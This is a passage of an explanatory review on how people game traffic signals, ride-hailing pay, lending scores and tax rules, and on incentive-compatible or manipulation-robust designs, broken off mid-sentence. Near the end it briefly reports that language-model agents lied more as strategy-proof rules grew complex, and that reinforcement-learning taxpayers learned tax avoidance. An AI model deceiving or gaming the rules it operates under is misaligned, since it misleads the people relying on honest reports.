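Much of this equipment sends data to vehicles instead of using their data to set the lights. Utah DOT (2026) describes junctions that broadcast the state of their signals so that cars can warn their drivers. Texas DOT (2026) describes a pilot in which equipment at five junctions and on 49 university buses warns pedestrians and cyclists about turning buses. The vehicles that do influence the lights mostly belong to fleets that the authorities know. Government Executive (2024) mentions emergency vehicles and school buses that can trigger a green. A small, known fleet is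 much easier to supervise than the general public, although false data about an ambulance could do more harm than false data about a car.

Mixed traffic, in which false data did the most damage to I-SIG, could last for decades. USDOT once estimated that 95 percent of vehicles would be connected 25 to 30 years after any requirement to put the technology in new cars. It proposed such a requirement but later dropped it, according to Connecticut Public (2024).

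## Can the rules be written so that gaming does not pay?

Detectors and fines make gaming less profitable after someone has found a way to do it. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, aims to choose rules that make honest behaviour each person's best response from the start. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) describes the field as "inverse game theory", since game theorists usually start from the rules and work out how people will play. A rule that does this is incentive-compatible, and it is also strategy-proof if honesty is best whatever other people do.

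The standard example is the second-price auction, in which everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $10 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is $7. She wins and pays $7 whether she bids $10 or $12, but if she bids $6, she loses and misses a gain of $3. If the rival bid is $11, she can win only by paying more than the item is worth to her. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so she can't do better than to bid $10. The price she pays is the item's value to the highest losing bidder, and many road schemes charge people on the same principle.

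### Why drivers refuse trips

Ride-hailing companies used to multiply a driver's pay during a surge by a factor such as 1.5. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2021), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, ask whether this gives drivers a reason to turn down some requests. They model a single driver who knows how long each trip will take and can refuse any trip without penalty. The driver wants the highest average hourly earnings over the long run, counting unpaid waiting time. Pay is incentive-compatible if accepting every request maximizes these earnings.

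When conditions never change, the driver's hourly earnings are

average pay per accepted trip ÷ (average wait for an acceptable request + average trip length).

Suppose a request arrives every 5 minutes on average, half the trips take 10 minutes and half take 30, and pay is $30 per hour of driving. A driver who accepts everything earns $10 every 25 minutes, or $24 an hour. One who accepts only long trips waits 10 minutes for each and earns $15 every 40 minutes, or $22.50 an hour. One who accepts only short trips earns $15 an hour. Every trip pays the same per minute, so refusing one only adds unpaid waiting. Garg and Nazerzadeh prove that, with a constant rate per minute, accepting every trip is best for any mix of trip lengths. It is still best if the driver also gets a flat fee per trip, as long as the fee is no more than the driver would earn by driving for the length of an average wait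 between requests, which is $2.50 here.

The result does not hold when surges come and go. In the paper's main numerical example, normal conditions last an hour on average and surges last 15 minutes. Requests still arrive every 5 minutes, and the average trip takes 20 minutes. The driver earns the rate in effect when a trip starts, even if the surge ends during the trip. If normal earnings are $24 an hour, as before, a surge factor of 1.5 raises them to $36.

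Suppose a surge has 10 minutes left and a driver gets a request for a 10-minute trip. The trip pays $7.50, and 35 minutes of normal work afterwards bring in another $14, for a total of $21.50 in 45 minutes. If the driver refuses and a 40-minute request arrives 5 minutes later, the driver earns $30 in the same 45 minutes. If no long request arrives before the surge ends, the driver earns only the $14. Refusing earns more on average if the chance of a long request is better than about 47 percent.

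In normal times, drivers have a reason to refuse long trips instead. If normal conditions last an hour on average, there is a 63 percent chance that a surge will start during an hour-long trip, while the driver is still earning the normal rate. Garg and Nazerzadeh show that when a surge multiplies the normal rate, a driver's best response can be to refuse trips above some length in normal times and trips below some length during a surge. Passengers then wait longer, and less strategic drivers get the trips that others refuse.

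### A pay rule that repairs this

Garg and Nazerzadeh's solution is to pay

w(τ) = mτ + z·q(τ)

for a trip of length τ, where q(τ) is the probability that conditions will have switched by the time the trip ends. The company sets one pair of constants m and z for surges and another for normal times. With the example's figures, and τ in hours, the probability that a surge will have given way to normal conditions is

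q(τ) = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−5τ)).

This comes to 45 percent of z for a 10-minute trip, 65 percent for 20 minutes and 77 percent for 40, and it never exceeds 80 percent. If z is $10, the bonus is about $4.50, $6.50 and $7.70. The bonus grows quickly at first because each extra minute uses up surge time that the driver could have sold to someone else. On long trips the surge would probably have ended anyway, so there is little more to compensate. In normal times the rule instead pays more per minute for long trips, to make up for the surges that drivers miss.

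Garg and Nazerzadeh's rule can always make every trip during a surge worth accepting, given the right constants. In normal times, they guarantee this only if normal earnings are above a certain share of surge earnings, which is about 66 percent by their formula with the example's figures. If surges pay far more than normal work, drivers earn more by waiting for the next one, and no pay rule can make them accept every normal trip.

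The bonus is nearly the same for most trips, so a flat dollar amount is a reasonable approximation. In the example, a bonus of $5 per trip costs the company the same on average as a factor of 1.5. Uber had begun to switch to flat bonuses, or additive surge, by the time the paper came out. Nazerzadeh also worked for Uber, and according to the paper, its theory informed the new design.

| Length of surge trip | 1.5 times normal pay | Normal pay plus $5 |
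|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $7.50 | $10 |
| 20 minutes | $15 | $15 |
| 40 minutes | $30 | $25 |

The driver with 10 minutes of surge left would now need about a 91 percent chance of a long request to justify refusing the short one. Additive surge slightly overpays short trips and slightly underpays long ones. Even so, in Garg and Nazerzadeh's calculations, it makes accepting every trip the best strategy in more of the conditions common in practice than multiplied pay does. For example, if surge work is twice as lucrative as normal work and a request arrives every two minutes, drivers should accept every surge trip under additive pay but not under multiplied pay. When surges last for hours, multiplied pay works better because conditions hardly change during a trip.

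The researchers also tested the idea on 503,383 trips that 3,811 drivers made in early 2017 for RideAustin, a nonprofit company in Texas that multiplied pay during surges. They compared what each driver earned in the 90 minutes after starting a trip with what a nearby idle driver earned. As the surge factor rose, long trips became more valuable to drivers but short ones did not. They then recalculated the fares with flat bonuses that cost the same overall. This raised the value of short trips during high surges by about $15 an hour, and trips of all lengths gained value as the surge rose. The recalculation assumes that drivers would have taken the same trips under the new rule, so it is weaker evidence than a trial.

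A model with one driver and no map leaves out a lot. *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (2025) models a whole population of drivers and finds the same problem. When long trips pay more, drivers refuse lower-paying requests, more of them sit idle, and each is less likely to get a request. Wang and Fielbaum point to a scheme by other researchers that sets prices by place and time, under which accepting every trip is an equilibrium.

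Additive surge also doesn't stop drivers from logging off together. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National described surges as flat dollar amounts, which is how the app shows additive surge, so the improved rule was probably already in use there.

### Booking a time to cross

Connected vehicles could reserve a time to cross a junction instead of waiting for a green light. The simplest rule is first come, first served, based on the times drivers request. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) shows that, without a further rule, two drivers would game this one by both claiming to be arriving immediately. The researchers therefore require each vehicle to cross at exactly its allotted time.

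Drivers still have reason to lie. Suppose crossing takes 4 seconds, and driver A wants to cross 10 seconds from now and driver B 11 seconds from now. If both are honest, A crosses at 10 and B at 14, which is 3 seconds late. If B requests 9.9 instead, B crosses then and A waits until 13.9. A can respond by requesting an even earlier time. The undercutting stops at about 9 seconds, because B would be just as happy to cross at 13 as at 9.

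Sayin and colleagues propose that drivers report their earliest possible and preferred times to software that makes the requests for them. The software finds the outcomes at which the undercutting could end and chooses the one with the least total inconvenience. In the example, A crosses at 8.5 and B at 12.5, so each is 1.5 seconds from their preferred time. They conclude that nobody has a reason to lie, because the software already follows each driver's best strategy.

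Their formula contradicts this. If B reports a preferred time of 10.5 instead of 11, the software assigns 8.25 to A and 12.25 to B, and B crosses a quarter of a second closer to the time B really wanted. A could also gain by reporting a later time. The software uses both drivers' reports to choose each driver's request, so B's lie also changes the request it makes for A.

The scheme has the same weakness as an average, which anyone can pull towards themselves by exaggerating. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes a rule that avoids this without payments by placing a shared facility at the median of the locations people report. If three people live at kilometres 0, 4 and 10 of a road, the median is 4. If the person at 10 claimed to live at 100, the median would stay at 4, while the average would rise from under 5 to nearly 35.

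### Selling priority

Most proposals for junctions that give drivers no reason to lie use payments. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (Rey, Levin and Dixit, 2020) describes auctions in which each driver who reaches the front of a lane states what delay costs them. Drivers cross in order of stated cost, highest first, and each pays the expected cost of the delay they cause to others.

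In one of their examples, three lanes meet and a car takes one second to cross. Once a lane's front position is free, another car has a one in three chance of arriving there each second. Drivers' delay costs are spread evenly between $5 and $10 an hour. A driver with a cost of $7 an hour, or 0.19 cents a second, faces a higher bidder in one lane and a lower bidder in the other. The higher bidder goes first, and there is a one in five chance that another higher bidder takes its place, so the driver's expected wait is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 seconds.

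The driver pays 0.45 cents, of which 0.32 is for delaying the lower bidder and 0.13 is for delaying people who have not arrived yet. Adding the cost of waiting brings the total to 0.69 cents. If the driver claimed the minimum cost, they would pay nothing, but they would wait 4.12 seconds on average, which costs 0.80 cents.

The charge for future arrivals is important. Rey and colleagues simulated a million drivers at a four-lane junction and compared their scheme with an auction that charged only for delaying the cars already there. That auction priced priority too low, so drivers could cut their total cost by overstating their value of time. With the full charge, drivers did best on average by reporting it truthfully in almost all cases.

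Ordinary traffic lights are harder to auction because they serve many cars at once. Roocroft and Rinaldi (2025), in *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles*, add up the bids of all the cars waiting for each green, and the group with the highest total wins. Each winner pays their own bid multiplied by the ratio of the runner-up group's total to the winning total. The auction is meant to limit how much traffic enters a congested district. With a limit of 250 vehicles an hour on one approach to a simulated junction, the auction let in 365 an hour on average, and a fixed plan adjusted for the same limit let in 608.

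Roocroft and Rinaldi assume that the system knows each driver's value of time, so their simulation doesn't test whether drivers would bid honestly. The payment rule seems to reward underbidding. Suppose a group bids 10 cents in total against a rival group's 6. A member who bid 2 cents pays 1.2 cents. If that member had bid nothing, the group would still have won by 8 cents to 6, and the member would have crossed for free. But if enough members underbid in this way, the group would lose.

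*Pay for intersection priority* (Lin and Jabari, 2020) describes a controller that lets drivers pay each other. It looks for a new crossing order in which the time saved is worth more than the time lost, and the drivers who gain pay those who lose. If the gainers save 10 cents' worth of time and the losers lose 4 cents' worth, the formula has the gainers pay 3.5 cents. Each side is then 1.5 cents better off than it would be, on average, if a coin toss decided between the old order and the new one. The losers are still half a cent worse off than under the old order.

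Lin and Jabari simulated what happens when one driver lies about their value of time and everyone else is honest. Without payments, exaggerating always helped that driver, and the researchers expect such a system to decay as honest drivers abandon it. With payments, lying in either direction tended to leave the driver worse off, though Rey and colleagues note that there is no formal proof of this result.

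Lin and Jabari also tested a cruder trick, in which a driver stops at the junction and blocks a lane to collect compensation from everyone who goes ahead. The driver lost money in every case they tried. Cars piled up behind the obstruction, which made that road more likely to win priority, so the driver had to pay instead of collecting.

### What can go wrong

These schemes depend on information about what people want. Rey and colleagues' payments are correct only if they are based on the true arrival rate of cars and the true distribution of drivers' delay costs. The researchers suggest that the system could learn both by observation. But if it learns the costs from bids, it needs honest bids before it can set the payments that lead drivers to bid honestly. Additive surge likewise works well only for surges of a certain length and size.

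People also have to believe that honesty is their best strategy. Wang and Fielbaum cite an experiment in which people played the same strategy-proof game differently depending on how the researchers described it. In another study they cite, AI agents built on language models mostly told the truth under strategy-proof rules, but lied more as the rules became more complicated. A driver with a second or two to state a value of time is unlikely to work through the mathematics of expected delay.

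Payments need a system that can identify each vehicle and collect from it, even when the amount is half a cent. A Sybil attack would let one driver pose as several bidders. A booking system also needs a way to punish drivers who miss their slot.

Auctions are also open to collusion. If one bidder values an item at $10 and another at $7, the second can agree to bid nothing, so the first wins for free and can share the $7 saved. Designers can separately require that the rules resist such deals. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes a fee rule for blockchain transactions that meets this requirement except when demand is rising sharply, as it does in a ride-hailing surge. Wang and Fielbaum mention that other researchers have studied remedies for driver log-offs, including bonuses and freeze periods.

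An auction in which people bid honestly may still be unfair. Lin and Jabari point out that value of time rises with wealth, so selling priority widens the gap between rich and poor, while the operator keeps the money. When Rey and colleagues simulated heavy traffic, waits grew steeply for the lowest bidders. Side payments at least give some money to the people who wait.

Another approach is to use a currency that can't be bought with money. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a karma economy in which everyone starts with the same number of tokens and bids them for things like priority on a road. The system shares the tokens that winners spend among all users, so the average holding never changes, and someone who gives way today has tokens to bid for priority later. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) reports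 an experiment in which 90 percent of participants did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped bidding actively.

Karma does not make honest bidding the best strategy, because the best bid depends on how many tokens a person has and how urgent their future trips will be. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) proves that a stable pattern of bidding exists but leaves open how people would learn it. Lin and Jabari think credit schemes would make travel too complicated to be practical.

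### Learning the rules from data

Economists can write down the best truthful auction for a single item, but the best auction for several items is often unknown. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained neural networks to find one. A network takes in the bids and outputs who gets what and how much they pay. Some requirements, such as not selling the same item twice, are built into the network, but the incentive to bid honestly usually isn't. Instead, training penalises regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying, averaged over many simulated bidders.

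According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), these networks rediscover the known best auctions for single items and beat strong alternatives where the best auction is unknown. But *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* notes that the method doesn't guarantee the best possible result. The penalty also allows training to trade some honesty for revenue. An average regret of one cent could mean that every bidder can gain a cent by lying, or that one in a hundred can gain a dollar. On a road with thousands of regular users, word of how to do this would probably spread.

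*Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (2025) explicitly trades off fairness against resistance to gaming, because no rule without payments can be both fully incentive-compatible and as fair as possible by a standard measure. Its trained network allocates resources more fairly than earlier ones without being easier to exploit.

Rules for roads must work over many decisions, because a driver's choice now affects the next opportunity, as it does during a surge. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (2025) designs such rules with two levels of reinforcement learning. The outer level adjusts the rule while the inner level searches for profitable ways to cheat it, and the rule is penalized for each one found. How well the rule prevents cheating therefore depends on how thorough the search is, and real drivers may try something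 it missed.

*Learning to Incentivise* (2026) trains a system to pay drivers to take routes that reduce congestion, within a budget. If such a route takes 14 minutes and the driver's fastest takes 12, the system offers slightly more than the value of 2 minutes. The paper does not test whether drivers would be honest, because its simulated drivers always take the cheapest option and the system gets travel times from the simulator. Real drivers who learned how it worked might pretend to need payment.

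Additive surge, an approximation of the theory, is the only one of these rules that a company is known to have used with the public on a large scale. Researchers have tested the junction auctions and the learned rules only on computers. Additive surge also requires the least from people, who only accept or refuse a trip and don't have to bid or report how much they value their time.

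## Can a model be trained to anticipate how people will respond?

Incentive-compatible rules are designed to make gaming pointless. A less demanding approach is to assume that people will game any rule and choose the one that leads to the best decisions after they have done so. Computer scientists call this strategic classification when the decision is a yes or no, such as whether to grant a loan. They assume that people can change their features, which are the recorded facts the rule uses, but that every change takes some money, time or effort.

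### Setting the bar higher on purpose

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 and wants to lend to everyone whose honest score is at least 50. A loan is worth $100 to an applicant, and raising the score costs $5 a point, so applicants will raise it by up to 20 points to get one. If the lender sets the cutoff at 50, everyone with an honest score of 30 or more gets a loan. If the lender expects this and sets the cutoff at 70, only people with an honest score of 50 or more will reach it, so the loans go to exactly the people the lender wanted to lend to.

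The lender is the leader in a leader-follower game. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, built this reasoning into training and applied it to spam filters. For each candidate rule, their training method works out how people would respond and counts the rule's errors on the altered data.

With the higher cutoff, someone with an honest score of 55 has to spend $75 to get a loan they already deserved. The cutoff also works only if everyone's costs are the same. If some applicants pay $10 a point, they will raise their scores by only 10 points, so a cutoff of 70 turns away those whose honest scores are between 50 and 60. A cutoff of 60 would fix that, but would let in people from the other group with honest scores as low as 40. Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2019), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, found that a decision-maker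 in this position rejects some qualified people from the group with higher costs and accepts some unqualified people from the other.

### Why the general problem is hard

The lender in this example has only one number to choose, but Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) proved in *Strategic Classification* that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because accepting one combination of features also attracts everyone who can easily imitate it, so the right decision on each combination depends on which others the lender accepts. With 30 possible combinations, there are more than a billion sets the lender could accept.

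They also found a type of cost that makes the problem easy. Suppose every combination of features z has a price p(z), and a person's honest features x give them a head start h(x). Changing from x to z costs p(z) − h(x), or nothing if that is negative. Anyone who wants the $100 loan will aim for the cheapest combination that the lender accepts. If its price is t, a person gets in when

h(x) > t − 100.

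The other combinations the lender accepts make no difference, so the lender only has to find the best t. The cutoff example fits this pattern, with p equal to $5 times the new score and h equal to $5 times the honest score.

### A regression that expects gaming

These results assume that the designer knows what it costs people to change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, show how to estimate the costs from an experiment and use them in training. Their rule sets an amount, such as the size of a loan, instead of a yes or no. It pays a person with features x

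a + b′x,

where a is a fixed amount, b is a list of weights, and b′x means each feature multiplied by its weight and added up.

Each person has natural behaviour x, which is what they would do if nobody were rewarding them. The cost of moving away from it grows with the square of the change, and a table of numbers C sets how fast. The diagonal entries of C give the cost of changing each behaviour, and the others show whether changing one behaviour makes another cheaper to change. A person who weighs the cost against the extra payment will choose

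x* = x + C⁻¹b.

If the off-diagonal entries of C are zero, each behaviour shifts by its weight divided by its cost, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's calculation, except that C can differ from person to person.

An ordinary regression picks the a and b that minimise the average of (y − a − b′x)², where y is the amount each person should get. Björkegren and colleagues instead minimise the average of

(y − a − b′(x + C⁻¹b))².

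The weights now appear twice because they determine both the payment and how people behave.

Suppose there is one feature with a weight of 1. If everyone raises the feature by 1, every payment is too high by 1, and the designer can correct this by lowering *a* by 1. People have wasted their effort, but the payments are as accurate as before. If half of them raise it by 1 and the other half can't change it, the best correction is to lower *a* by 0.5, which leaves half the payments too high by 0.5 and the rest too low by 0.5. These errors remain because the designer can't tell who has changed their behaviour.

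The only way to reduce these errors is to reduce the weight, which ignores some real differences between people. Suppose the right payment is exactly x, a person's natural score, which has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that half of people can change their behaviour, and that they shift their score by b, the weight. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.77 then lowers the typical error from 0.5 to about 0.38, even though the rule now underpays people with high natural scores.

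The method can raise the weight on a behaviour when the people who find it easiest to change that behaviour are the ones who should get more.

LASSO, a common way to simplify a regression model, penalises large weights and drops the least useful features. It doesn't solve the problem of gaming, because it selects features using data on how people behaved before they had a reason to game the model. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, LASSO dropped the less predictive of two features first, even though that feature was harder to fake.

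In another of their simulations, the most predictive of three features is also the easiest to change, and a random half of the people find every feature ten times as easy to change as the other half do. Ordinary regression had a typical error of 0.5 on the training data, but about 65 once people responded. For the method that anticipates gaming, the typical error was about 2.7 on the training data and 2.6 once people responded. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to show a case where gaming matters a lot, and the simulated people followed the formula exactly.

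### Measuring the cost of gaming in Nairobi

To test the method on real people, the researchers built a smartphone app that imitates digital credit, in which lenders use data on people's phone use to decide whether to lend to them. About 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time of the experiment. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster spent several months studying a lender's decisions using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

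The team worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and Wi-Fi connections. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

For the first 19 weeks, the researchers measured how hard it was for people to change their behaviour. Each week, some participants got a flat payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally behaved. Others got a reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A shilling was worth about one US cent. A few rewards were negative, so participants lost money each time they behaved that way. The researchers assigned the rewards at random, so they could attribute differences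 in behaviour to the rewards.

The table shows some of the estimated costs. The last column is one divided by the cost, which is the change the formula predicts for a reward of one cent per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Predicted weekly change for one cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 18 more |
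| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 1 more |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3.1 million | almost none |

Sending more texts is easier than receiving more calls, which depends on other people. The average length of a call is hard to change because it depends on every call a person makes. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

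The individual estimates are rough. In a simpler analysis, paying people a cent per text produced about 25 more texts, with a standard error of 16. Rewarding one behaviour sometimes changed another. For example, people who earned money for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them. The researchers couldn't measure most of these side effects precisely, so they set them to zero. The response grew roughly in proportion to the reward, as the formula predicts, but people reacted less to penalties.

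### What happened when the researchers published the rule

In the final weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as a certain kind of person, such as a high earner or someone with above-median intelligence. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a rule trained either with LASSO or with their own "strategy-robust" method. Each rule used at most three behaviours. Some participants learned only which trait the rule predicted. Others also saw how much each behaviour was worth and got a calculator that worked out their earnings.

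For income, the LASSO rule paid 0.63 cents per call made, deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.07 cents per text received. The strategy-robust rule paid 0.54 cents per call, deducted only 0.11 cents per text sent and did not count texts received. It also deducted 0.12 cents per evening text, because evening texts were somewhat harder to manipulate.

People who couldn't see the rule mostly guessed wrong. Only 38.5 percent of the changes in their behaviour were in the direction the app rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when the rule was published.

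The researchers measured a rule's error by comparing what it paid people with what they should have received. The table shows the typical error per person.

| Target and method | Rule kept secret | Rule published |
|---|---|---|
| All targets, LASSO | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| All targets, strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |
| Income only, LASSO | $3.55 | $3.68 |
| Income only, strategy-robust | $3.53 | $3.48 |

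Publishing the LASSO rule increased its error by 23 percent, compared with about 11 percent for the strategy-robust rule. The published strategy-robust rule had an error 9.3 percent higher than the secret LASSO rule, which is the relevant comparison for a lender that uses a secret standard model and is deciding whether to publish a strategy-robust one.

The published strategy-robust rule's 51-cent advantage across all targets is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but its advantage for income alone is not (p = 0.495). The estimated benefit also changed between drafts. In 2020, Björkegren and colleagues put the two losses from publication at 23 and about 8 percent. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) put them at 17 and 6 percent, and the strategy-robust rule had the smaller loss in both drafts.

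### How far to trust the result

Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income and intelligence, two of the traits the app predicted. Roughly half the participants should have received $10 for intelligence and the rest nothing, so paying everyone $5 would have given a typical error of about $5. Without gaming, the LASSO rule's expected error was $4.97, so a flat payment would have been nearly as accurate, and no one could have gamed it.

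Other targets were probably easier to predict, such as the number of texts a person had sent in their first week. Texting is also the behaviour that takes the least effort to change. Targets like this may account for much of the difference between the two methods.

The choice of targets also favoured the new method. In the online appendix to the journal version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say that they preferred targets for which the two methods produced sufficiently different rules. They acknowledge that this tends to select cases that are more sensitive to gaming. The plan they registered beforehand included the comparison but not this criterion. The AEA RCT Registry, a public database of economics experiments, describes a trial that compares naive and manipulation-proof rules at different levels of transparency.

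Many participants had already earned rewards for the behaviours used in the final rules, which might have taught them how to respond. When Björkegren and colleagues excluded these participants, the published strategy-robust rule still had a lower error than LASSO ($4.11 against $4.68).

The model's forecasts were less accurate than its rules. It predicted that the error of the published LASSO rules would rise to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. For the strategy-robust rules, it predicted $4.02 and the actual error was $4.13. The researchers suggest that the method works by avoiding the kinds of rules that are prone to gaming, and that it may not need exact costs to do this. If so, a designer with only a rough idea of the costs could still benefit. Being too cautious also did little harm, since the strategy-robust rules had only 8 cents more error than LASSO on data without any gaming.

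Differences in how much people respond mattered more than the average response. Without the unexplained differences in gaming ability, the researchers' model predicted the performance of published rules no better than a model in which nobody responds. This agrees with the example above, in which only an uneven response leaves errors that the designer can't remove.

### What would be different on a road

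The 2023 draft extends the method to decision trees, which follow a series of yes-or-no questions, but the field experiment tested only linear rules, which add up weighted behaviours. A learned traffic signal usually uses a neural network, whose response to each extra car depends on everything else it observes.

Each participant also responded alone, and the formula assumes that one person's best response doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Drivers' best responses do depend on other drivers, so a designer would have to predict the response of the whole network, as in the few studies in which drivers and signals learn together. The formula also leaves out people acting as a group, so an experiment that rewarded Uber drivers one at a time would miss their coordinated log-offs.

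Participants had less than a week to respond to each rule, and the final phase lasted about two months, whereas a commuter can study the same signal for years. In that time people might find easier ways to game a rule, but the model assumes that how hard this is stays the same. If someone shares a method that makes a false message ten times easier to send, the formula predicts ten times as many.

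Some tricks don't fit the cost formula. The researchers also surveyed people who weren't in the experiment, asking how much Kenyans would change their phone use for money. One respondent pointed out that if a reward depended on call length, two friends could leave a line open all day. The formula assumes that each extra minute takes more effort than the last, but keeping a line open takes no extra effort.

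Measuring costs would be harder for a road authority, because it would have to vary signals or prices at random. But it might not have to follow the same drivers for long. Björkegren and colleagues got almost the same cost estimates as with the full data when they used only one rewarded week per person and averaged over repeated random selections of weeks.

### Simulated taxpayers who learned to game

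If experiments on real people are too expensive or disruptive, a designer can train a rule against simulated people. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) did this for income tax in *The AI Economist*. Their simulated workers, of varying skill, gather wood and stone and earn money by trading them and building houses. A simulated government sets tax rates for different levels of income and shares the revenue equally. Both are trained by reinforcement learning, the workers to earn more for less effort and the government to maximise total output multiplied by a measure of equality.

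Training the tax policy and the workers at the same time is unstable, because each new tax schedule changes what the workers should do, and each change in their work changes which schedule is best. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers learn without taxes first, then introduced taxes gradually.

The workers learned to avoid tax in a way that nobody had programmed. They alternated between years of high and low income, which reduced their average tax rate. This works wherever the tax rate on extra income falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 40 percent on the first 50 coins and 20 percent on anything above that. A worker who earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 40 coins in total, while one who earns 100 coins in the first year and nothing in the second pays 30.

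The planner learned from the same simulation, so its tax schedule took this behaviour into account. The schedule scored 16 percent better on the combined measure of output and equality than the best alternative. The alternatives included a well-known formula by economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates according to how strongly people's incomes respond to them. In a later paper, the researchers found that the planner arrived at the tax schedule that is optimal in economic theory when they tested it in a much simpler economy, where each worker makes a single choice.

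Zheng and colleagues then recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a simplified version of the game for money. With these players, the planner's schedule balanced output and equality about as well as Saez's formula did, and it did better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes. The schedule therefore still worked with people it had not been trained on, but it lost most of its advantage over Saez's formula.

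### Language models in place of people

Reinforcement learners like these learn only by trial and error inside a game. More recent studies use language models instead, since these were trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, simulated up to 100 workers. Each was a language model that was given a description of a person based on US census statistics and decided how much to work. Another language model proposed changes to the tax rates and was given the workers' responses. Among these simulated workers, the rates it settled on produced higher total welfare than the rates from Saez's formula.

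In Wang and Fielbaum's ride-hailing simulation of Manhattan, drivers accepted far more of the platform's offers to move once they could read its rules. People in Kenya also acted on a rule much more when they could read it. Real drivers haven't faced the same offers, so we don't know whether the size of the change in the simulation is realistic.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave language models detailed information about individual Americans and compared the models' answers with those people's own in 19 studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and the models' answers varied less than the people's did. This lack of variation is a serious weakness when training a rule to resist gaming, because the errors that are hardest to remove come from differences between people. A simulated population that is too uniform would make a rule look safer than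 it is.

Language models also tend to overestimate how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that when models predicted people's choices between gambles, their predictions were closer to the choice with the best average payoff than to what people actually chose. A controller trained on simulated people like these would be prepared for more calculated gaming than it will probably meet. Simulations can therefore make a rule too cautious about calculated gaming and not cautious enough about other behavior.

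Training a language model on records of real decisions can improve its predictions of how people will respond. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the model predicted the choices of people it had not seen better than existing psychological models. But these were mostly short laboratory tasks. People who game a fare or a signal have weeks to experiment and can learn from each other, and there is no comparable record of how they do it.

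Even inaccurate guesses about how people respond can be useful. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 171 people, including 13 experts, and the costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with those measured in the Kenyan experiment. The researchers used the survey costs to train new rules, then estimated how the rules would perform if people responded as the experiment suggested. The survey-based rule for income achieved about four-fifths of the improvement over LASSO that the rule based on measured costs did, but the one for intelligence achieved no improvement.

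## Does retraining catch up with people who keep adapting?

Engineers can also deploy the controller, collect data on what people do, retrain it on those data, and repeat, without predicting how people will respond. This is common practice, and it avoids measuring what gaming costs people, a step Björkegren and colleagues took in Nairobi. But each new version changes people's behaviour again. The updates might never settle, or they might settle on a rule that does worse than another would have.

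### Forecasts that change the traffic

Suppose a service forecasts the share of drivers who will use a road by repeating the share it counted the day before. Drivers avoid roads that are forecast to be busy, so if the forecast is f, the share who come is 0.9 − 0.6f. A forecast of 30 percent brings 72 percent of drivers. The next forecast is 72 percent, and only 47 percent come. The following days bring 62 and then 53 percent, and the share gradually approaches 56 percent, where the forecast matches the share who come.

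If drivers react twice as strongly, the share might be 1.1 − 1.2f. A forecast of 50 percent would come true, but a service that starts by forecasting 45 percent gets 56, then 43, 59 and 40. The swings grow until the road is full one day and empty the next.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because publishing a forecast would change the activity it was meant to predict. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has read it. Both versions of the road have such a forecast, but daily retraining finds it only when drivers react mildly.

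### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out a general condition in the paper that founded the study of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it will later meet. Let θ be the numbers that define a model, D(θ) the data that people produce once the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss, or error, on a data point z. Each retraining chooses

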